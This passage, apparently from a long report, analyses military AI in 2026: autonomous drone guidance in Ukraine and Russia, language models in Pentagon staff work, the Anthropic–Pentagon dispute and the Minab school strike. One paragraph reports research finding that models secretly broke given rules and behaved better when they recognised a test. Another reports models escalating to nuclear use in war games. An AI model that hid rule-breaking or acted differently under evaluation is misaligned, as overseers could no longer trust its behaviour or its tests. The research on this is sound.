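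Tsvok defends keeping a human in the loop and argues that the acceptable level of autonomy depends on how serious a mistake would be. But he also expects that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. How the centre measures success will affect how it handles this conflict between human control and speed. Tsvok names a goal of eliminating 50,000 Russian personnel a month, and says the centre is still working out with military units how to measure AI's contribution. The centre could count casualties and minutes saved without learning how often commanders had followed a bad recommendation.

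## Ukraine and Russia: drones that steer themselves to the target

Once software or a soldier has found a Russian gun, a small drone usually carries the explosive to it. The pilot steers by radio, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says drones carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes, as Thomas reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

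A drone's weak point is its radio link to the pilot. Both armies place jammers around bunkers, artillery and tanks to drown the signal in noise, and a jammed drone usually crashes. Hills and the curve of the Earth also block the signal when a drone is flying low and far away. The link therefore tends to fail close to the target, where steering matters most. Terminal guidance works around this by having the pilot pick a target while the picture is still clear, then letting onboard software track it and steer the drone the rest of the way.

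In the earlier cases, the problem was a shortage of time or staff. Here, the operator can't communicate with the drone, so without delegation it would often crash rather than attack under human control.

A drone can instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control and can't be jammed. Both armies turned to cables in 2024 and early 2025 because target-following software wasn't yet good enough, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). But each cable-guided drone still needs its own pilot, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" says autonomy would let one operator direct strikes on several targets at once.

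### The attack at Borysivka

In 2025 a surveillance drone spotted signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes what followed. Jamming defeated two attacks with ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then tried a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lipa's navigator, Bober, compared the camera's view with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived by itself. It lost its link on the way down but carried on and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the strike. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

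Lipa's last chance to intervene came when the link dropped, not when he flipped the switch. Invented but plausible figures make the difference easier to see. Take a drone that flies at 25 metres a second, a pilot who locks on from 1,500 metres, and jamming that starts 600 metres from the building:

1. At 0 seconds the pilot locks on and lets go of the controls.
2. For the next 36 seconds the drone steers itself, but the pilot still sees its picture and can turn it away. The pilot is on the loop.
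3. At 36 seconds the drone enters the jamming and the link fails. From this moment nobody can override it.
4. At 60 seconds it hits the building.

If a family walks out of the building at second 30, the pilot has six seconds to notice them and react. The crew of the second drone may clearly see a family walk out at second 40 but be unable to do anything. The pilot doesn't know in advance when the link will fail, and by the time the picture freezes, it is too late to intervene.

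Human override works well while the pilot's link to the drone holds. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a terminal-guidance module called Underdog. In a field test that The New York Times watched, a drone using Underdog chased a moving car, and the test pilot twice took back control just before impact. But pilots use such modules mainly when they expect to lose the link, so the override is least dependable in the attacks for which armies buy them.

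The period when the pilot can't recall the drone can also grow as the technology improves. Early versions of Underdog could take control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 the fifth version could do so from 2,000 metres. At 25 metres a second, that lengthens the period from 16 seconds to 80. An earlier handover gets the drone through a wider area of jamming, but the pilot has to decide from farther away, using an image that may be more than a minute old at impact.

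A drone locked onto a target is like an artillery shell, which nobody considers an autonomous weapon, in that its operator can't recall it. But the drone follows whatever its software takes to be the target, which can change on the way, while a shell flies to a fixed place. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris.

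Lipa and Bober were much better placed to notice a mistake than the officers who approved Lavender's names in Gaza. They had another drone's report and a map, there were two of them looking, and they apparently had enough time. But if they had made a mistake, they could only have watched it happen, whereas an officer in Gaza could have stopped a strike hours after approving it.

### Which functions the armies have handed over

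In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. That finding is now 18 months old, and it has held up better for some functions than for others:

| Function | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | In regular use on drones, on trial for ground robots |
| Target lock and terminal guidance | In wide use, though probably still on a minority of drones |
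| Target recognition | In use as an aid to pilots, with many misses |
| Choice of target | On trial or only claimed, mostly for narrow tasks |
| Coordination of several drones | On trial |

**Navigation.** Jammers block satellite positioning as well as the pilot's link, but a drone can still navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. According to Euromaidan Press, which interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, Ukrainian drones do this on short flights and on deep strikes into Russia. Ground robots are further behind. In early 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly explored autonomous navigation for them. In December 2026 soldiers of the Achilles brigade tested such a system on a combat mission, which Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) calls a world first. Autonomous navigation alone takes little control away from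 people, provided that someone still looks at what is there when the machine arrives.

**Target lock** has spread furthest since the 2025 finding. In 2024, Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, while the country built nearly two million drones in total. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 modules. Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's AI centre A1, told LB.ua in June 2026 that guidance over the last stretch of flight was among the most prominent uses of AI on the market. But The New York Times reported in December 2025 that drones under full human control were far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. No public count shows how often pilots who have a module switch it on.

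Recognising a target is harder than holding a lock on one, because the software has to work out what a patch of the picture shows as well as follow it. Reports conflict on the range at which drones can do this. CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain much of the gap, since a cheap one shows a distant tank as only a few pixels.

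Camouflage is an even harder problem. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. The developers had trained the software on a lot of footage of Russian tanks, but the officer said it "still misses quite a lot of stuff". CSIS also lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the factors that have slowed wider use.

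Developers are more optimistic. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and would soon match the best pilots. But the figures in Hipp's demonstration were the software's own confidence scores, not measured accuracy. WhoWhatWhy reports that a Ukrainian system can tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart, but gives no error rate.

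Nearly all the public complaints are about misses, but false alarms are the main danger to civilians and friendly troops, and no figures on them seem to be public.

With target lock, the pilot chooses which lorry the drone attacks. If the pilot specifies only the kind of lorry and the drone chooses which one to attack, it becomes an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that this ability to choose targets "is still missing". Walrus said in the same article that both sides already have it but don't use it widely. In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") reported that AI still couldn't fully replace the operator.

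The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as choosing a target. The Ukrainian company X-Drone has trained software to search for a stationary object, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. Someone has already chosen the oil depot, and the tanks are large and don't move, so the software decides little. Software that searches a wood for any rocket launcher and attacks the first one it finds decides far more, including whether the object is a launcher. There is little public evidence that either army does this reliably.

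The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, fall between those that lock onto a target a person has picked and those that choose their own. Ukraine has said that its drones used AI to find and strike the aircraft when they lost signal (Business Insider, *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*). People had selected the airfields and the type of aircraft long before, but when a drone lost signal, software may have had to find the particular aircraft.

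**Coordination.** Ukraine has software that lets pilots pass a drone to one another or organise several into a closely timed attack. Tsvok described swarms, in which the drones divide the work among themselves, as trial projects that need further development. Swarms would leave people less time to watch each drone, even if a person approved every target. If one pilot releases six drones at once and each takes 60 seconds to arrive, the pilot has an average of ten seconds to watch each of them.

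### Did hit rates really rise to 80%?

The most quoted argument for terminal guidance is that it raised the accuracy of Ukraine's small attack drones from 30–50% to about 80%. David Kirichenko of the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, makes this claim in War Room's *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare*. He doesn't give a source for the figures or explain how they were measured.

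CSIS reports a different rise in the hit rate, from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, in a study that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a financial interest in the modules. It also says that an attack now often needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Eight drones per hit implies a hit rate of about 12%, which is consistent with CSIS's starting range but not with a starting rate of 30–50%, at which crews would have needed only two or three. The two sources give similar final hit rates, but their starting rates can't both describe the same average. Each may be right about some units, because skill, weather and jamming vary so much along the front.

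A hit rate depends just as much on what counts as a hit and which attempts are counted. In a hypothetical example, a brigade launches 100 drones. Forty crash or lose their way before the pilot can lock on to a target. The other 60 lock on, and 48 of them hit. The hit rate is 80% of locks but 48% of launches. A manufacturer could honestly quote the 80%, though the brigade's supply officer would worry about the 48%. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point on the target.

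Some soldiers and technicians who work with such weapons told The New York Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. The software could still improve results greatly under jamming, because even mediocre software does better than an excellent pilot who can't see anything. It may help beginners most, since CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

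A convincing test would put modules on a random selection of each crew's drones and count every launch. Until someone publishes such a test, it seems safe to conclude that terminal guidance helps a lot where there is jamming, but not that 80% is the average.

A hit rate also measures only how well a drone steers. A drone that hits the wrong lorry counts as a success unless somebody checks the lorry. Kirichenko quotes two Ukrainian drone pilots who have roughly this worry. Danylo accepts help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat, and Vasyl doesn't think algorithms should be trusted with human lives.

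### Interceptors and the minister's 95%

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design, and Ukraine shoots many of them down with cheaper interceptor drones. In June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced a system that automates 95% of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. According to Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*, the operator watches the targets move, selects one and authorises the attack. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, identifies it and homes in.

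So the 95% figure describes the share of one interception that the machine carries out. LB.ua's wording makes it easy to misread as the share of all interceptions that are automatic. Fedorov didn't explain whether the figure measures steps, seconds or something else. If it measures seconds, the operator's single click could take up nearly all of the remaining 5% and still include the whole decision to attack.

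The system was also new. It had passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region, and the ministry was expanding its use. For scale, UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* cites the army's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, as saying that Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026. That total covers interceptors of every kind, most of which presumably had a human pilot until much later in the flight.

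There is a strong case for handing more functions to AI. Some of Russia's newer drones have jet engines and fly at 500 to 600 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, Katola writes in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026). That is a tenth of the minute that Patriot crews had. At 550 km/h, a drone covers about 900 metres in six seconds.

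The machine's task is also simpler in the air than on the ground. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners at the start of the invasion, and no civilian object there resembles a Shahed the way a timber lorry resembles a rocket launcher. But friendly aircraft and other interceptors still fly there, as friendly jets did over Iraq in 2003. The operator's click protects them only if the operator knows more about the object than its marker on the screen shows. Fedorov didn't say in his announcement whether the operator can call the interceptor back.

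### A1's conditions for a turret that fires alone

Tsvok gave LB.ua an example of when a gun could fire without a person. He said a turret that recognises objects automatically could operate by itself if its users clearly understood which direction the enemy was coming from and were absolutely certain that no friendly forces were in the area. If civilians might be present, he said, the challenge would be managing and reducing the risk.

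The first two are conditions. The third is less firm, because Tsvok names civilians as a problem to solve and doesn't rule out autonomous fire near them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* reports that the turrets now in use fire under an operator's remote control, and that Tsvok says Ukraine isn't building fully autonomous weapons.

Under conditions like these, a person exercises control when switching the turret on rather than at each shot. This can work, and for a narrow field of fire it may work better than a tired soldier with a joystick. But the conditions have to stay true for as long as the turret is on. A commander may be right at 8 p.m. that no friendly troops are ahead, and a lost patrol may come back that way at 2 a.m. Patriot crews in Iraq likewise left automatic mode on in conditions that didn't suit it. A1's conditions would be much stronger if they expired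 after a set time and the turret stopped firing unless someone confirmed them again.

They also don't account for surrender. A Russian soldier who comes forward to surrender approaches from the expected direction, with no Ukrainian troops near him, and any software that recognises soldiers will recognise him, but attacking him would be unlawful. In a CSIS study, a captured Russian said he saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered.

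The conditions are harder to meet over a larger area. Kirichenko describes Ukrainian plans for an unmanned "kill zone" 15 kilometres deep along the front, which might later reach 40. A soldier can watch one forest track and be fairly sure who uses it, but a strip 40 kilometres deep may contain villages, and nobody could be absolutely certain who everyone in it was.

### Russia's programmes

Russia used some of this technology before Ukraine did. In mid to late 2023, its forces began using Lancet-3 drones with machine vision, which can lock onto a target's image. In February 2024 Fedorov was still promising a Ukrainian equivalent. The Lancet's lock was unreliable, as the debris pile showed. Footage suggests that the drone could hit some guns and launchers, but doesn't show it pursuing camouflaged ones. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack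 drone. They say it strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

The Institute for the Study of War also reported on a different Russian drone, which a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described in May 2025 as flying in groups of two to six, with wings in different colours so that the drones can recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day. The drones were said to detect, classify and select targets by themselves, without an operator to authorise the strike. If that is accurate, Russia was testing autonomous weapons in combat by May 2025.

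Investigators can tell from a wreck that a drone carried a camera and a powerful processor, but they can't easily tell what its operators allowed it to do on a given flight. In Stepanenko's later, more modest description of Russian practice, the operator still chooses the target and the drone is increasingly able to pursue it. Russia has said less and less about its military AI since 2022, so most of what is public comes from its opponents and from recovered drones. Ukraine's claims are biased toward overstatement, since its ministers and companies need to raise money.

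Russia can concentrate production on whatever works and quickly build it in large numbers, as it did with fibre-optic drones. It has no equivalent of Delta to train its software on, though it is trying to build one. Hipp, whose company has studied data from Russian attack drones, said their AI was "getting better and better". According to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed*, Russia has also partly built AI into the strike drones that attack Ukrainian cities, where a recognition error is much more likely to kill civilians than in a trench line.

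### One wrong drone or a thousand

A drone that locks onto the wrong object can usually do only the damage of one small warhead, within a kilometre or two of the target the pilot chose. This is an important advantage of terminal guidance. A pilot must make a new decision for each locked drone, whereas Lavender's errors could spread across a list of 37,000 names.

Every copy of the software inside the drones shares the same faults. Ukrainian companies design their modules to fit many machines, from small attack drones to long-range ones and the turrets on ground robots. If crews made 500 attacks a day with one version, and after the first snowfall its lock slipped from the vehicle to a dark object beside it in one attack out of five, there would be 100 wrong strikes on the first day. Human pilots also make mistakes in snow, but their mistakes vary from pilot to pilot, and they learn from them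 the same day.

Whether a fault spreads depends on the function it affects. As long as pilots choose the targets, a fault in recognition mostly just deprives them of some help, because they can look for themselves. Pilots don't catch a fault in the lock, because it appears after they have handed over control. If software also chose the targets, a single recognition fault could send many drones at the same kind of wrong object, with no pilot checking the choice.

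Developers can repair such a fault in every drone with one update, which they can't do for human carelessness, but they first have to hear about it. An attack drone destroys itself along with any record it carries, and under jamming the pilot's video stops before impact. At Borysivka a second drone filmed the result. A crew without one may record a lost signal and assume a hit, and a hundred such entries would look routine. To notice such faults, armies would have to film a sample of locked attacks from outside the drone and introduce each update in a few units before the rest.

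For now, the variety of Ukraine's drone software gives some protection against enemy tricks. At least 200 Ukrainian companies are working on AI, and many train small models on their own data, so the models are unlikely to all fail in the same way. But Ukraine is approving standard modules so that it can buy them faster and in larger numbers. If a few products come to dominate, an enemy will need fewer tricks to fool them, because a disguise that works on one copy should work on every copy. After Operation Spiderweb, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them to confuse the drones' software.

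## Language models in intelligence reports, planning and logistics

A military headquarters works mostly with text, such as reports, diplomatic cables, orders and requests. Large language models can read and write all of it, so one model can take on many staff jobs that would once have needed separate software. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in 2024. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude initially powered all the language tools in the Maven Smart System.

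Palantir's documents and demonstrations, along with a former Maven official, describe these uses:

- **Answering questions.** An analyst asks about the battlefield in ordinary language, and the model replies from Maven's combined data.
- **Finding patterns.** The model takes in thousands of objects that computer vision has detected and looks for changes over time.
- **Drafting plans.** It helps analysts interpret what an enemy intends and proposes courses of action.
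- **Handling disclosure requests.** Before sharing intelligence with an ally, staff have to check whether policy allows it. Maven tracks these requests and has a policy library that uses a language model.
- **Building more tools.** Staff who can't program can build and release functions that run on a language model.

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, a job that once took 50 minutes now takes one. But CSIS, which repeats the claim, doesn't explain how the official measured speed, which steps the figure covers or whether errors became more common. The claim is better evidence that the models save a lot of time than of exactly how much.

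### Thirty-three apps in two weeks

The use of these tools in logistics is better documented. US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo around the world and evacuates the wounded. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command put data scientists in its operations centre beside the officers on duty. Ryan Samuelson, its chief data and AI officer, said the team built about 33 apps in Maven in the first two weeks and had to produce a working version of each within 24 hours (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

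One app read State Department cables for the command's political adviser and summarised those likely to affect the command's work, such as cables about new limits on bases or on flights over a country. Another took about 15 seconds each morning to summarise a day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander, a job that used to take four or five people hours.

An officer can check the number of late aircraft against the database. The summary of cables is harder to check, because no database lists the ones that should have worried the political adviser.

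### Why a summary is hard to check

Omissions from an AI summary are harder to spot than wrong labels on an image. When software labels a lorry as a launcher, an analyst can check the label against the picture in a few seconds. A summary is read in place of its sources, so the reader can't see what it leaves out. Suppose 300 pages of cables arrive overnight, with ten items that affect flights. A summarising app reports nine of them correctly but omits the tenth, a government's closure of its airspace from Thursday. An adviser checks the cables behind the nine items, finds no mistakes and trusts the app a little more. To find the tenth, the adviser would have to read all 300 pages, which is the work the app was supposed to save.

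Readers can follow links to the original cables to catch other errors, such as an item the model invented or "an unconfirmed report of a possible launcher" that it turned into "a launcher". To find omissions, the adviser needs to sample the original pages, just as someone needs to sample video to find vehicles that a filter left unmarked. If the adviser reads 30 of the 300 pages each day, chosen at random, and the app leaves out one item a day, the adviser has about an even chance of catching at least one omission within a week. This takes a tenth of the old reading time. It is too slow to help with Thursday's flight, but it would eventually show that the app was unreliable.

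Errors in logistics often come to light when the command carries out the plan. For example, a government may refuse a flight that the plan assumed it would allow, which loses the command some hours and fuel. But if an intelligence summary leaves out the one report that contradicts the rest, the omission may never be discovered, particularly if the army acts on the summary and destroys the evidence in the process.

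The danger grows when a language model works from the output of other software. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, an analyst could look at the 105 boxes and reject the 45 that held ordinary lorries. If a language model reads the boxes first and reports "105 launchers, most of them near the river", the analyst sees a plausible number but not the lorries counted in it. Palantir described a similar arrangement in March 2026, in which Maven's assistants answer questions about objects that another company's AI has detected. The obvious safeguard is to give the model only detections that a person has confirmed, though this reduces the time saved.

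Draft plans have the same weakness, because a commander who receives three courses of action from a model can compare them but may not think of a fourth that it left out. Staff officers also leave options out, but the commander can ask them what they rejected and why, and they remember the discussion. A model will generate a fluent answer to the same question, but that answer may not describe how it produced the draft.

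Some managers are pushing their staff to use these tools more. One US official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but staff who rarely work without the tool may lose the skills they need to spot a bad summary.

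### Models in war games

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make or advise on decisions about war. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model could choose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever gave in, though models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

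These results are alarming, but they don't show what a model would do in a headquarters. The models were playing national leaders, with no staff or allies to restrain them and no real cities at stake, and they may have treated the crisis as a game to win. They also played only one another, so there is no rate for human players under the same rules to compare with theirs. The effect of the deadline seems the most relevant finding for staff work, because military planners nearly always work to a deadline. If a deadline in the prompt changes the advice, two headquarters with the same evidence could receive different recommendations without knowing why.

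*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in a role closer to that of an adviser, giving them 400 scenarios written by experts and asking what a state should do. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others, and the models often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A planner who uses only one model would have trouble noticing such a tendency, because each answer can look sensible by itself. The models tested are now old, so the ranking is out of date, but an army could still run the same scenarios on every new model before its planners use it.

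Models may also act outside their instructions. Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed in court that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk is greater when a model acts as an agent with little supervision. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI models sometimes secretly broke rules they had been given, and did so less often when they recognised they were being tested. A model could therefore behave better in a military evaluation than in use. There is no public evidence that this has happened in a fielded military system, where a mundane omission is probably a more likely failure.

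### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon had to remove Claude from systems that already depended on it because of a dispute over who may set limits on a model's use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

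Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the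 court record linked this exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on the uses themselves than on who should decide. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out both, while the Pentagon regarded the law as the proper limit.

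Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on. This is a good reason to choose a different supplier, and nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. The lawsuits concerned the Pentagon's other actions.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the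 company.

### How much control the supplier had

Anthropic's restrictions acted as a weak outside check on the military's use of AI. The court found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. It also could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. A monitoring tool in the government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not intervene. The company therefore had few ways to notice a forbidden use and no technical way to stop one, which left it to rely on its contract and on asking questions.

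It could still influence the next version. Developers replace a Claude model with a newly trained one rather than updating it in place, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. These tests should find common faults but could miss a rare one that appears only in particular circumstances, whether or not someone planted it.

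The government at first claimed that Anthropic might interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that the company might deliver a "poisoned" new version. But it also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so changing suppliers removes a company the Pentagon didn't trust but leaves the problem of testing.

### Two courts, two laws

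Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she held that it did not cover Anthropic's conduct. She also doubted that the fear of sabotage was sincere. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract and written that they were "very close".

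The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive was irrelevant. The judges answered the point that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model by saying that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

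Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the government's demands and being named a security threat, according to Bot Mutiny.

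The different definitions explain much of the conflict between the rulings, and the appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts also seem to disagree about why the government acted. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. In the meantime the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

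### Seven months to replace a model

Whatever the courts decide, the dispute gives a rare measurement of overriding by a whole institution. The Pentagon's leaders had decided to withdraw a model, had the authority to do it and faced no resistance from the model or its maker. It still took them about seven months:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump orders agencies to stop, with a six-month phase-out |
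| 5 March | 6 | The Pentagon tells its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 8 June | 101 | The Pentagon is reported to be still testing replacements |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), and the last entry from a BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) ("The Pentagon stops using Anthropic's AI tools"). The 180 days ran out on 1 September, so the Pentagon finished about five weeks late. Maven's move was quicker and took perhaps four months, judging by Michael's statement in September that all of its work had moved "months ago".

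The delay arose because the Pentagon depended on one supplier. Michael said it had been "single-threaded", and that connecting another model to classified networks takes far more work than using one on a public cloud. In the meantime the military reportedly kept using Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, although Michael's memo of 2 March had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

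The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude in less than seven months. Trump allowed six, the two sides were still negotiating in March, and nobody had found a dangerous fault in the model. Civilian agencies moved much faster. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon could presumably have done the same, but officers would have lost the tools in the first days of a war.

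An institution can override a language model within hours by switching it off, if its staff can still do the work without it. If they can't, it has to replace the model, which takes months. If Transportation Command found a serious error in its morning summary, it could go back to the four or five people who used to write it, provided they still worked there and remembered how. Armies could test whether their staff can still do such work by turning the tools off for a day during an exercise.

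The Pentagon has since reduced its dependence on a single supplier. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than both. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to present the change as a success, and users' preferences and a model's speed don't show how often its summaries are wrong. Users who had learned Claude's typical mistakes also had to learn those of the new models, which are probably different.

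Staff with several models could also give the same 300 pages of cables to two of them and look at the items that appear in only one output. This would catch some omissions in minutes, but not those that both models make, and models trained on much the same text may well leave out the same things.

Someone also needs the authority to act on what such a check finds. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the Pentagon declined in November to confirm who was directing the Maven programme. An anonymous source said the last known director had left. Department officials presumably know whom to call about a faulty model, but Congress and the public can't tell who is responsible for withdrawing it.

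## The Iran campaign of 2026 and the strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. That morning, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A wall had separated the school from a neighbouring naval base for about ten years, but the database that US planners used still listed the building as part of the base.

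### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026 summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* suggests an even faster start. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) puts the campaign's total at 13,500 US strikes, almost all of them supported by Maven.

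"Support" could mean different things for different targets. If a rocket launcher drove out of a tunnel on the second day, the software might find it, propose it as a target and suggest a weapon. For a naval base that had been known for decades, it might only rank the weapons. Reports conflict on how much the software did to find targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, an account of the military's preliminary inquiry, says that Claude does not directly create targets. Both could be true if Claude mostly sorted and summarised targets that were already in the database.

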